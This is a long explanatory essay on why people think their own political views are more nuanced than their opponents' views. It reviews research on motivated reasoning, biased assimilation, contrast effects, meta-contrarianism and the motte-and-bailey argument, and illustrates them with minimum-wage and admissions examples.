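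Linville and Jones proposed that people use fewer characteristics to think about unfamiliar groups. If you judge someone on only one or two characteristics, those will often be all good or all bad, and your verdict will be extreme. With six, you will probably find some of each and reach a more moderate verdict. Linville and Jones's experiment was about race rather than political opinions, but the same reasoning applies to how complicated a person's view seems.

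Suppose Marcus has six considerations in mind about a plan, four against it and two in its favor, and mentions some of them at random. If Helen hears two, there are 15 possible pairs. Both considerations are against the plan in six of those pairs and for it in one, so Marcus will sound completely one-sided 7 times out of 15, or about 47% of the time. If a friend hears four of the six, Marcus will sound one-sided only 1 time in 15, or about 7%. Helen is as fair as the friend but has heard less. In real conversations, people probably sound one-sided even more often, because they tend to mention the considerations that support the verdict they are defending.

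Helen may know more opponents than she realizes. Druckman and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew survey in which more than 80% of Americans had at least some friends in the other party. But people often avoid talking about politics with such friends. A coworker may have rejected the plan after much worry. If he never mentions it, Helen won't think of him when she pictures the plan's opponents, and is more likely to think of the man who wrote to the newspaper.

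Most of these problems would mislead a fair-minded listener too. Even the neutral students in the Howard Beach study exaggerated the gap between the camps, perhaps partly because they had followed the same public arguments as the partisans. These problems may also help explain why students who rejected the graduate's plan were so wrong about other rejecters. On a campus where few people admitted to rejecting it, they might not have met many.

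A careful listener would allow for what she hadn't heard. Helen knows that Marcus has made only two remarks. If she treats them as his whole view, she is making much the same mistake as the people who read a one-sided article about a school and felt well enough informed to decide, and she can make it without disliking him. But allowing for a small sample isn't enough if the sample is also skewed. If the plan's opponents seldom mention their doubts in public, listening to a hundred of them would only make Helen more confident that they have none.

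## What does motivated reasoning add?

Helen could miss Marcus's doubts even if she had no wish to think badly of him. But people in a dispute usually want the policy they have defended to be a good one, and they want to have reached their view by thinking carefully. Motivated reasoning, in which wishes like these shape how people reason, could make Helen's view of the plan feel careful to her even if her thinking was one-sided.

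### Building a case that looks fair

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. What they want to believe influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind. A student who hopes to do well may remember more good grades than bad ones, and sincerely conclude that her prospects are good. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". The student thinks she has been fair because she doesn't notice that she used only part of what she knows, or that she might have used the rest to argue for the opposite conclusion.

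Wanting a particular answer may affect only which question a person asks. Kunda describes an experiment in which some people considered whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted. The first group recalled more examples of their own extraverted behavior and judged themselves more extraverted. People tend to look for examples that fit the idea they are testing, whatever they would like the answer to be. So if Helen asks herself whether the graduate's plan would help poor students, and Marcus asks himself whether it would be unfair, they may both search honestly and find different examples.

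Motivated reasoning could also make a view seem subtle to the person who holds it. Suppose Helen reads two reports on universities that have tried similar plans. The first says that most of the students did well, and she is pleased and moves on. The second says that many dropped out. She wonders how many universities it covered, whether the students had to take jobs to pay their rent, and whether tutoring would have helped. These are good questions, but she could have asked most of them about the first report too. She ends up with several new distinctions that all protect her view, and she clearly remembers spending an hour on the evidence against it.

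Helen's view has become more detailed but no more ambivalent. Her distinctions are reasons for giving the second report less weight, so she accepts no more points against the plan than she did that morning. If Marcus spends the same hour finding fault with the first report, he too will feel that he has thought hard, and he may see Helen's distinctions as excuses. This account goes beyond the experiments, which measured how people judge evidence but not how nuanced they think their own views are.

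### Harder questions for unwelcome evidence

The first part of the account, that people work harder on unwelcome arguments, has direct support. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs than on ones that agreed with them. The participants also tried harder to refute the contrary arguments and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006) reported a similar imbalance in how people respond to information about gun laws.

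Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, had described the same tendency in people's judgments of research. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods and some criticisms of them, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the study had been carried out. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general dislike of one method could not explain the ratings.

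*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) compares the original ratings with those of 118 people who took part in an exact replication online in 2014:

| Who gave the rating | Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | Study finding that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
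| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In every row, people rated the study that supported their view about 2 to 3 points higher than the one that opposed it. But the opponents in 1979 rated even the study they agreed with slightly below the middle of the scale, perhaps because they had just read criticisms of it.

Kunda's theory also fits how the 1979 students responded before they read any criticisms. After seeing only that a study had found a deterrent effect, supporters said their belief in deterrence had risen by 1.9 points, and opponents said theirs had risen by 0.7. After reading about the study's methods and criticisms of it, opponents said it had lowered their belief by 1.0. Kunda concludes that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and believe it if they can't. The replication supports this less clearly, since opponents' belief barely changed (0.2) after they saw the result alone.

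The experiment became famous for also claiming that reading the same mixed evidence drives the two sides apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favorable to capital punishment, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favorable. People in the replication reported the same pattern of change. But according to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that compared people's views before and after reading has found that the sides moved apart. The original study also had no control group. When researchers randomly assigned people to read different mixtures of evidence, both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they had read.

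Other follow-ups had similar results. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people judged essays on two controversial issues in a substantially biased way, and polarization appeared in the changes people reported in their own attitudes. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that moderate people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. So the biased ratings seem well supported, while the polarization is mostly in people's accounts of themselves. Those accounts are still relevant to the asymmetry, because if people think mixed evidence has strengthened their case when their position has hardly changed, they will also tend to think their position came from the evidence.

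Even careful readers seem to show this bias. In a 1989 experiment by Kunda and a colleague, people read about a study linking caffeine to a serious disease. Those with reason to dislike the result thought less of the study's methods than other readers did, but they had read carefully enough to tell its stronger features from its weaker ones. Remembering that you read something carefully is therefore poor evidence that you read it fairly.

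### Distrust without a motive

Even if you would love to be 40 pounds lighter, you will suspect your bathroom scale if it shows you lost 40 pounds overnight, because the reading conflicts with everything else you know about your weight. Similarly, someone who already has good reason to think the death penalty deters murder can suspect a study that finds no effect, and look harder for its flaws, without wanting that belief to be true.

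In Lord's experiment, supporters and opponents differed both in what they wanted to be true and in what they already believed, so either difference could explain their ratings. Psychologists raised this objection to research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised it again in 2020.

Many later studies have the same weakness. Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, showed 351 Americans an 87-second video of the 2017 Women's March, a peaceful protest prompted largely by Donald Trump's inauguration. They asked how often various things had appeared in it, including nine that reflected badly on the protesters and hadn't appeared. Trump supporters recalled an average of 1.6 of the nine, and other participants recalled 0.9. About 14% of Trump supporters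 remembered people breaking windows, compared with about 5% of the others. The two groups were equally likely to recall neutral things that weren't there, such as pets, so the difference wasn't simply due to Trump supporters having worse memories. But they may have expected such protests to be violent, and people often fill gaps in memory with what they expect, so the difference may not be due to motivated reasoning.

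Principles raise a similar problem. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* (Simunovic, Dorfman and Katzir, 2024) reports a survey of 498 Israeli Jews. Supporters of the government's plan to limit the Supreme Court's power put majority rule ahead of other features of democracy, such as minority rights, more than opponents did. People may have chosen the principle that suited their side, but someone who had always cared most about majority rule would also have had a good reason to support the plan.

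To show that a motive matters, researchers need to compare people who want different things but start with the same beliefs. Kunda tried this in 1987 by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men's consumption made no such difference, although men presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine. This is better evidence for a motive, but it isn't conclusive, because a woman who has drunk coffee for years and feels well also has some evidence that it isn't seriously harming her.

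### Debaters who draw a side

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions that randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion, so chance decided which side each debater wanted to win. The two groups should on average have started with the same beliefs, but their beliefs about relevant facts shifted toward whatever suited their assigned side, and they became more confident in that side's position.

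The debaters' reported beliefs were probably sincere. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), explains that they learned their side shortly before the debate and had incentives from the researchers to report their beliefs truthfully. Debaters also became more willing to donate money in ways that matched their side. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after debaters heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and when Schwardmann and colleagues increased the incentives for accuracy tenfold.

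Prior beliefs can't explain this result, but preparation might. Someone who has just spent time looking for arguments against a motion knows more of them, much like the people who read only one side of the case about the school's water supply. If a shortage of opposing arguments were the whole explanation, an hour of debate should have removed most of the effect, though debaters may still have remembered their own arguments best. On Kunda's account, motivation and preparation aren't really rival explanations, because wanting to win affects people's judgment by leading them to look for one kind of argument.

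Few people have their political views assigned to them, but many have to defend a view in front of others. If Helen agrees to speak for the graduate's plan at a meeting, she may spend an evening preparing and end up more confident that the facts support her, and she will remember the preparation as research.

### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) designed an experiment in which prior beliefs should make no difference. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on nine politically charged topics and some neutral ones. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler expected Republicans to want the answer to be higher and Democrats to want it to be lower.

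Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. They didn't know which source had sent the message and had to judge how likely it was that it came from True News.

Suppose a Democrat guesses 52, and the message says that the answer is greater than 52. If the true figure is above 52, the message came from True News, and if it is below 52, it came from Fake News. By her own account these are equally likely. If she also thinks that the two sources were equally likely to be chosen, the probability that she is reading True News is

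(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The same calculation applies if the message says that the answer is less than 52. A Republican who guessed 60 would receive a message about 60 and should also answer ½. Their beliefs about crime may differ, but neither has a reason to trust a "greater than" message more than a "less than" message.

The comparison with each person's own guess is essential. If the message had instead told the Democrat that the figure was above 60, which she thought only 20% likely, the probability of True News would be (½ × 0.2) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8) = 0.2. She would be right to distrust the message, and an observer couldn't tell whether she did so because of her beliefs or her wishes, which is the problem with Lord's experiment.

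On the political topics, people rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. Since the average rating was 57%, that means roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. Ratings of messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The gap was larger among people who felt more strongly about the parties. It was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics, and Thaler found it again with new participants a year later.

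People also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by 6 points, but not on the neutral topics. This can happen when people's wishes have already biased their guesses, because a true message then tends to push them back toward the facts, while a false one pushes them further in the direction of their bias.

People could still favor welcome messages without unfairly distrusting the others if they make their first guess in a hurry, then think of more reasons for their party's answer when they see the message. Thaler found no sign that people spent more time on good news, with averages of 14.6 seconds for welcome messages and 14.8 for unwelcome ones. But participants also didn't examine the unwelcome messages at length, as Edwards and Smith's participants had, and a one-line message gave them little to examine. Thaler's result is good evidence that wishes affect trust,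 but it doesn't show people producing the objections and distinctions that might make a view feel subtle.

### Are clever people better at fooling themselves?

If people need a plausible case before they can believe what they want, those who are good at building cases should find it easier to believe what they want. Someone who understands statistics, for example, could find a real flaw in an unwelcome study that other readers would miss. Dan Kahan and his colleagues have argued that people with more numerical and scientific skill often use it selectively to defend beliefs they already hold. Others think biased judgments come mainly from too little knowledge or reflection, which would make clever people less prone to them.

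Stolp, Finn and colleagues tested these predictions in Germany in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (2026). In their main study, 1,359 people judged whether 20 statements about climate and energy or migration and security were true. The correct answer suited the political left for half the statements and the right for the other half. For example, building an electric car takes more energy than building one with a combustion engine, which suits the right, and Arctic summer ice has shrunk since 1980, which suits the left.

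The researchers adapted signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell true from false from any bias in their answers. They converted each person's two success rates to a standard scale and took the difference. Someone who got 80% correct when the truth suited the right and 50% when it suited the left would score about 0.84 toward the right, and someone with equal success rates would score 0.

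Education was almost unrelated to how strongly people leaned in either direction (a correlation of 0.01). People who knew more about politics leaned slightly more (0.15), while those who were better at telling true statements from false ones leaned slightly less (−0.09). The study therefore gives little support to either prediction, although its tests of knowledge and accuracy were not very reliable, which could hide a stronger relationship.

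Party loyalty alone also didn't explain the leaning. Age, sex and party accounted for about 28% of the differences between people, and adding political values, such as attitudes to tradition and immigration, raised this to 47%. When the researchers started with values, adding party raised the figure by only 2 percentage points. In a country with many parties, then, people with similar values may lean the same way even if they support different parties.

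Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a motive produced these leanings. A left-wing reader may know about Arctic ice because her newspaper covers it, and may never have read about the energy it takes to build cars. The researchers also kept only statements on which left- and right-leaning people differed in the expected direction, so the scores are better for comparing people than for judging how biased Germans are overall.

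There is some evidence that people with higher cognitive ability dislike their opponents more. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) used national surveys from 2012 and 2016 in which Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test and rated how warmly they felt toward more than 20 groups, such as feminists and Christian fundamentalists. The table shows the model's estimate, on a 100-point scale, of how much colder people felt toward a group at the opposite end of the political spectrum than toward one at their own end. "Lower" and "higher" mean one standard deviation below and above the average vocabulary score.

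| Participants | Lower vocabulary score | Higher vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, 2012 | 12 | 38 |
| Liberals, 2016 | 30 | 51 |
| Conservatives, 2012 | 34 | 44 |
| Conservatives, 2016 | 34 | 33 |

Higher scores went with a wider gap among liberals in both years, but among conservatives only in 2012. The researchers then preregistered a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a tempting first answer and think again, using data they hadn't yet seen from 3,498 people. They found no relationship between reflection and animosity. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because the later data recorded which of two groups people preferred rather than how they felt about each one.

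More able people could show this pattern without reasoning in a more biased way. Cassario and colleagues suggest that they may simply be better at recognizing which groups share their values, much as the politically sophisticated participants in Cely's experiment knew which views usually go together. Together with the evidence on the bias blind spot, these results suggest that ability doesn't protect people from the asymmetry, but they don't show that clever people are generally better at fooling themselves.

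### What a wish explains

A wish to be right can't be the main reason people exaggerate the distance between two camps, because the neutral students in the Howard Beach study exaggerated it too. Better explanations are the ideas everyone shares about people who take sides and the skewed sample of opinions everyone hears.

Motivation is more useful for explaining why people's mistakes favor their own side. People know their own thoughts better than anyone else's, but this makes allies look simple as well as opponents. A one-sided article can persuade a reader of either conclusion. Neither effect explains why people trust an uninformative message more when it suits their party, or why stronger partisans do this more. The debaters also moved toward the side they had been randomly assigned.

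A wish can also affect how people compare themselves with others. Thaler asked participants how well they had done on the first twelve questions compared with 100 other people, then sent them the same kind of message about their guess. They put more trust in messages saying they had done better than they thought. In a separate 2021 paper, Thaler reported that only men did this systematically, while women on average treated good and bad news alike. If people want to be well informed, some probably also want to be nuanced, and will more readily accept evidence that they are.

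Motivation may also explain why people can keep disagreeing even when they share much of the same information. People who read about the fictional school had no obvious reason to resist the arguments they had missed, but Helen has more to lose. She may shift her view slightly toward an unwelcome report, as people did in the capital punishment research, and still judge the report to be poor. She would then be better informed but also have more objections, and might be even more convinced that Marcus hadn't thought the matter through.

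Researchers could test whether motivation contributes directly to the asymmetry by having debaters draw a side and then, before they prepare, asking them how nuanced each side's case is. The two groups would know the arguments equally well and would not yet have defended either side. If they already thought the case they had drawn was more nuanced, the most likely reason would be that they wanted to win.

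## How can almost any position be described as the balanced one?

People who call their view balanced choose which two views to place it between. Helen may want her view to be nuanced, but she can describe it that way without distorting anything, by saying that she stands between people who want fixed racial quotas and people who want universities to ignore disadvantage altogether. Marcus can say, also truthfully, that he stands between people who would reserve places by race and people who would stop even recruiting in poor school districts.

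Nearly everyone in a dispute can call their own position balanced without making a factual mistake, because any number of people can each hold a view that falls between two others. Two opponents can't, however, both hold the more heavily qualified view in the same respect.

### Five views of the minimum wage

Suppose a state is choosing a new hourly minimum wage, and people have proposed five options: no minimum at all, $10, $15, $20 and $30. Supporters of the middle three might say:

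| Proposal | What is wrong with going lower | What is wrong with going higher |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Where a town has only one large employer, it can pay almost nothing | Small shops in poor towns would close |
| $15 | Nobody can pay rent on $10 | Many jobs in rural counties don't yet pay $20 |
| $20 | In the cities, people on $15 still need public benefits | Most workers earn less than $30 now, so nobody knows what would happen |

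Anyone who heard only one of these speeches might think the speaker held the sensible middle position. Each speaker admits that a minimum wage can be too low or too high, and each can point to cruder positions on both sides of their own.

People at either end of a debate over the minimum wage can also present their position as the balanced one, though less easily. A supporter of a $30 minimum can point to somebody who wants $50, or who wants the government to set everybody's pay. No minimum can be lower than zero, so someone who wants no minimum wage has to compare positions on a different question. If she wants the state to top up low wages out of taxes, she can say that the real question is how to help low earners. Her position then falls between leaving that help to charity and requiring employers to pay for it.

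The more questions people can choose from, the easier it is to find one that puts their position between two others. Suppose people take positions on three unrelated questions, each with five possible answers ranged along a line, and a fifth of them choose each answer. The chance of being at either end on any one question is 2/5, so the chance of being at an end on all three is (2/5)³ = 0.064. About 94% of people could therefore truthfully say that there were people on both sides of them on at least one question. Real opinions tend to be correlated, which would lower the figure, but people also have more than three questions to choose from.

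The middle can also move when nobody changes their mind. If proposals for a minimum wage range from $0 to $30, the midpoint is $15. If one more person proposes $60, the midpoint becomes $30, although a $30 minimum wage would have the same effect on jobs as before. It therefore helps to know how many people hold the views on either side of a "balanced" one. If almost nobody wants $60, proposing much less than that is not much of a concession.

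### How the middle looks from either end

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes each virtue as lying between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and overconfidence. But a courageous person looks overconfident to a coward and cowardly to an overconfident person, so people at each extreme see the person in the middle as closer to the other extreme.

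Someone who wants a $15 minimum wage may sound like a spokesman for employers to a supporter of $30, and like a union organizer to someone who wants no minimum. The supporter of $15 may then take criticism from both sides as proof that he has got the balance right. But supporters of $10 and $20 also get criticism from both sides, so it can't show which of the three is right.

Aristotle distinguished the right amount from the halfway point. In *Nicomachean Ethics 1106a25*, he grants that six is midway between two and ten, but says the right amount for a person is neither too much nor too little for them, and so is not the same for everyone. He also thought some acts, such as murder, have no right amount. His remark about the extremes was an observation about character, and he offered no systematic evidence for it.

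Psychologists later found something similar in an experiment on political opinion. In the 1950s Oklahoma still banned the production and sale of spirits. Voters had rejected repeal five times since 1907, according to Jackman and Sherif in *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*. People there called supporters of the ban "drys" and its opponents "wets".

In 1957 Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif published *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Reactions to Communication and Attitude Change*, which reported an experiment on the dispute over banning alcohol. They used a scale of nine statements, from a total ban that covered even light beer to no restrictions at all. They recruited about 180 committed supporters of a ban ("drys"), mostly from temperance and church groups, only 25 committed opponents ("wets"), and about 290 people not selected for their views.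 One of the messages they tested was mildly wet and matched the sixth statement, which would allow alcohol to be sold in limited quantities for special occasions.

Committed drys thought this message was wetter than it was, and committed wets thought it was drier. Psychologists call it a contrast effect when people exaggerate the difference between a message and their own position. People whose views were close to the message made the opposite mistake, called assimilation, and thought it was closer to their own views than it was. They tended to find it fair, while those far from it tended to call it biased.

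Suppose a dry stands at 2 on the scale and the message stands at 6, four points away. If contrast leads her to place the message at 7, she overestimates the distance between them by a quarter. She may also conclude that a speaker who was trying to find a compromise is an ordinary wet.

Unrepresentative opponents can't explain this result, because everyone judged the same message. Dislike of the other side might explain it, but contrast also occurs where nobody has a side. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, found both assimilation and contrast when people judged how heavy small weights were after lifting another weight for comparison. They expected opinions to follow the same pattern. For example, someone who thinks peaceful atomic power is five years away might say six or seven after hearing that experts expect at least ten.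 Under other conditions, people reject the new figure and hold on to their own more firmly.

The Oklahoma experiment included only 25 wets, so its evidence for that side is weak. The ratings may also reflect how people use words more than how they understood the message. A lifelong teetotaler might understand what the speaker proposed and still call it "very wet", just as an Alaskan and a Floridian can agree on the temperature and disagree about whether the day is warm. Nobody asked participants how *complex* the message seemed, so the experiment better explains why moderate opponents look extreme than why they look simple.

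The other explanations for why so many views seem balanced come from essays and philosophical arguments, and their evidence consists of examples.

### A ladder with no agreed bottom

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, proposed one answer in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010). In his first example, people who have recently become rich buy flashy things so that nobody will think they are poor. Families who have been rich for generations don't have that worry, so they can set themselves apart from the newly rich by *not* buying such things. This is called countersignaling, which means showing that you have a quality by not bothering to display it.

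Alexander thinks people do the same with opinions. If the case for one side of a question is obvious and the case for the other is subtle, arguing for the subtle side makes a person look clever, even if that side is wrong. Someone who wants to look even cleverer can return to the obvious side. For example, any child knows that death is bad. A contrarian points out that it makes room for new generations and gives people a reason to get things done. A "meta-contrarian" replies that these benefits are tiny compared with the harm, so death is bad after all.

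An argument about the minimum wage could develop in the same way:

- **The common view:** Low-paid workers need more money, so the state should raise the minimum wage.
- **The reversal:** When workers cost more, employers hire fewer of them, so a higher minimum hurts the people it is meant to help.
- **The reply:** Some employers have so little competition for workers that they pay less than the work is worth to them, so they could pay more without cutting jobs.

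A woman who gives the reply knows the reversal well and thinks its supporters stopped after their first economics lesson. But she recommends the same thing as the common view, a higher minimum wage. If the reversal's supporters hear only her recommendation, they may assume she never had that lesson. Each side then thinks it has already considered and answered the other's view.

People can also disagree about which view is the obvious one, where the ladder starts. Among shop owners, the common view may be that higher wages lead to fewer jobs, which would make the argument about employers with little competition the clever reversal. Marcus could call helping disadvantaged groups the obvious idea and say he has seen the problem with doing it by race. Helen could start from treating every applicant alike and say she has seen why it isn't enough.

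Alexander warns that an opinion's place in such a sequence is not evidence of whether it is true. He agrees with the child and the meta-contrarian about death. On global warming, though, he sides with the people in the middle, who accept that it is a serious problem, against both those who simply deny it and the more sophisticated skeptics. He advises people to be suspicious of an opinion if holding it makes them feel superior and they enjoy arguing for it.

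Alexander supports the theory mainly with a list of examples, which other people might sort differently. He also suggests that contrarians still feel like contrarians after their view becomes the normal one, but says his only evidence is introspection. Researchers could test the theory by asking supporters of all three views to rank the same list of arguments from naive to sophisticated. If Alexander is right, each group should rank its own arguments near the top, above its opponents' arguments.

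### Correcting different mistakes

A view may also seem balanced to someone because it corrects a mistake common among the people they know. Alexander (2013), in *All debates are bravery debates*, considers arguments in which both sides see themselves as a brave minority opposing a powerful orthodoxy. He thinks both sides can be describing their own experience accurately. Someone who grew up with constant criticism may need to hear that they should go easier on themselves, while someone who grew up with constant praise may need to hear the opposite.

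Suppose Nina and Tom both want a minimum wage of $15. Nina works for an association of restaurant owners, most of whom want no increase, so at work she talks about how much workers pay in rent. Tom volunteers for a campaign that wants $30, so he talks about the shops that would close. Someone who overheard them both would think they disagreed. Each is adding some balance to the discussion in their own group, but would sound one-sided in the other's group.

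In *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Alexander says that groups often form around one half of a balanced truth. One group might stress that some regulations do harm, and another that some are necessary. Such a group could help people who had neglected its half, but he thinks it more often attracts people who already lean that way, and they then encourage one another to go further. He worries that his own posts are correct in general but wrong for the people who read them.

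Someone who spends her evenings reading about harmful regulations may therefore feel that she is correcting an imbalance, even though everyone she talks to made that correction years ago. Alexander suggests asking whether about as many people need the opposite advice, and whether you chose to be in the audience for the advice you hear. If both are true, the opposite advice deserves at least as much thought. He doesn't recommend reversing all advice, because some of it, such as not playing Russian roulette, is right for everyone.

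Alexander's evidence here is a friend whom one such group had helped, another friend's objections to a blog about marriage, and his impressions of his patients and readers. The affirmative action experiments suggest that people can wrongly feel outnumbered, since supporters of the graduate's plan thought they were in the minority when they were the majority. But the researchers didn't ask whether feeling outnumbered made the supporters feel brave or balanced.

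### The careful version and the slogan

Most political positions have a short version and a long one. A campaigner's placard might read "Raise the wage", but she would tell a friend that she wants a $15 minimum wage, phased in over three years, with a lower rate for teenagers and a review if unemployment rises. Her opponent's placard might read "Save our jobs", but he would tell a friend that he could accept $12, or more in the cities, and wants a tax credit for low earners to make up the difference.

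Each long version has three qualifications, and each slogan has none. If the campaigner compares her long version with her opponent's slogan, her position looks more nuanced. If he compares his long version with her slogan, his does. If they compare the two long versions, or the two slogans, the positions look equally nuanced. The slogans needn't be weak men, since both sides may use them and think they sum up the case well. Comparing a long version with a slogan is unfair because one side has had more room to explain itself.

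People can easily compare the long version of their own position with the short version of the other side's without noticing, because they know their own arguments well and mostly see the other side's slogans. A researcher could measure how often this happens by showing people both versions of each side's position and asking which one they normally have in mind.

A person can also switch between versions of a position in the middle of an argument. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named one form of this after the motte-and-bailey castle. People lived on the pleasant land of the bailey, retreated to a stone tower on a mound, the motte, when attackers came in force, and went back out when the attackers gave up. In Shackel's comparison, a person retreats from an exciting claim that is hard to defend (the bailey) to a dull one that is easy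 to defend (the motte).

For example, someone might say that "minimum wages destroy jobs". If a critic mentions an increase that did no visible harm, the speaker says he only meant that a high enough minimum would destroy some jobs, which hardly anybody denies. When the critic leaves, he goes back to opposing a rise to $15 on the grounds that it would destroy jobs. His opponent can do the same by saying that higher minimums don't destroy jobs, then retreating to the claim that some small increases haven't destroyed any.

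Shackel had dishonest arguers in mind, and he took his examples from postmodernist philosophers. But a sincere person could make the same move. When a critic challenges him, he remembers the cautious claim, which he does believe, and concludes that she has caricatured him. She remembers the bold claim he actually made and concludes that he is being evasive. The exchange makes him more confident that his view is nuanced, while she becomes more confident of the opposite.

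In a later post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel wrote that a motte and bailey is a body of claims rather than a fallacy. The fallacy comes when somebody uses the arguments for the cautious claim as if they supported the bold one. He also thinks the criticism can apply when different people make the two claims, as when a movement's zealots advance the bold claim and its more careful members defend the cautious one.

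That extension is risky, because almost every large movement has both careful and careless members. An economist who has said only that a very high minimum wage would cost jobs isn't responsible for everyone who says that all minimum wages do. It makes more sense to ask which claim a person's recommendation depends on. If he opposes a $15 minimum because it would cost jobs, he needs evidence about $15 or something close to it. If he has evidence only about $50, his cautious claim is true but doesn't support his policy.

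Shackel wrote that identifying a doctrine as a motte and bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) says that obscurities in his account complicate some of his stronger claims, including this one. The claim does seem too strong, since most serious theories have a secure core with some riskier ideas around it, which is fine if the people who hold the theory say which is which. Shackel analyzed particular texts, and Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped popularize the idea, but neither his analysis nor the idea's popularity shows how common the maneuver is, or whether people see it more readily in their opponents than in their allies.

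### When asking for nuance costs nothing

The sociologist Kieran Healy argued in *Fuck Nuance* (2017) that his colleagues demand nuance too often. If a sociologist proposes that people with more education live longer because they understand medical advice better, a critic can always ask about income, neighborhoods, or how all of these interact. The critic doesn't need evidence that these matter to the question, because every theory has to leave something out. If the sociologist adds everything the critics ask for, she ends up describing the world instead of explaining it.

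Healy describes three "nuance traps". One is to keep adding detail until there is no theory left. Another is to keep expanding a system of concepts until no finding could count against it. The third is connoisseurship, in which people "call for the contemplation of complexity almost for its own sake" (quoted in Carrigan, 2017, *The aestheticised mode of social theorising*). The connoisseur implies that anyone who simplifies has a coarser mind, so saying "it's more complicated than that" can be a claim about the speaker's refinement as well as about the subject.

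The same remark is just as easy to make in a political argument. Helen can tell Marcus that fairness is more complicated than he thinks, and he can say the same to her about disadvantage. Both will be right, since neither can mention everything, and both may feel they have won something. But neither has given the other a reason to change their mind about the graduate's offer.

Healy argues from how theories work and from his knowledge of his own field. He didn't measure whether papers with more qualifications explain less, or whether people who ask for nuance want to look refined. His target is also narrower than his title suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Do we overvalue nuance?* (2015) said that an early version of the paper had a lot of nuance itself, but that Healy was being consistent, since he was complaining about nuance as sociologists practice it. In an interview quoted in MetaFilter's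 *Seriously, fuck it," explains the paper’s abstract* (2015), Healy said it makes little sense to oppose nuance as such, because what counts as nuance depends on whom you are talking to and why.

Carrigan accepts that nuance doesn't necessarily lead to better explanations, but says it can help in particular cases. Those cases may be more common in politics than in sociological theory. A sociologist can ignore rural counties to get a simpler model, but a legislator who sets one minimum wage for the whole state can't, because it will apply to people there too. This doesn't settle whether complex views are generally more likely to be true.

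A defender of nuance can also reply that some qualifications change what a speaker is willing to support. Someone who says "The effects of a minimum wage are complex" hasn't committed herself to anything, but if she says "I support $15, but not in counties where most jobs pay less than that now", she has to oppose her own side in some places, and other people can tell what evidence would change her mind about a particular county. If Helen said that she would turn down the graduate's money unless the places went to poor students, Marcus could see that her worry about better-off families affected her answer. If she would take the money on any terms, the worry may still be sincere, but it doesn't affect what she wants the university to do.

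## How accurate is the picture of the simple opponent?

Helen may be partly right about the people who disagree with her, because some opponents are extreme and some repeat whatever their side is saying. To find out how often people misjudge their opponents, researchers have compared guesses about opponents' views with the views opponents report, asked people to write out the other side's reasons, and scored how complex each side's arguments are. These studies found that people know their opponents' reasons fairly well but are much worse at judging how much opponents differ from one another and what they value. Some evidence suggests that people with extreme views make simpler arguments, but whether the left or the right argues more simply depends heavily on the topic.

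### How far apart, and how alike

Most studies of false polarization measure where people think the average or typical opponent stands. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, asked about the spread of views within each party. Their five studies, with 9,405 American adults, covered abortion, border control and gun control. Participants gave their own view on an 11-point scale, and most then placed tokens on the same scale to show where they thought 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans stood. On the abortion scale, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, 0 meant that abortion should never be forbidden and 10 that it should never be permitted.

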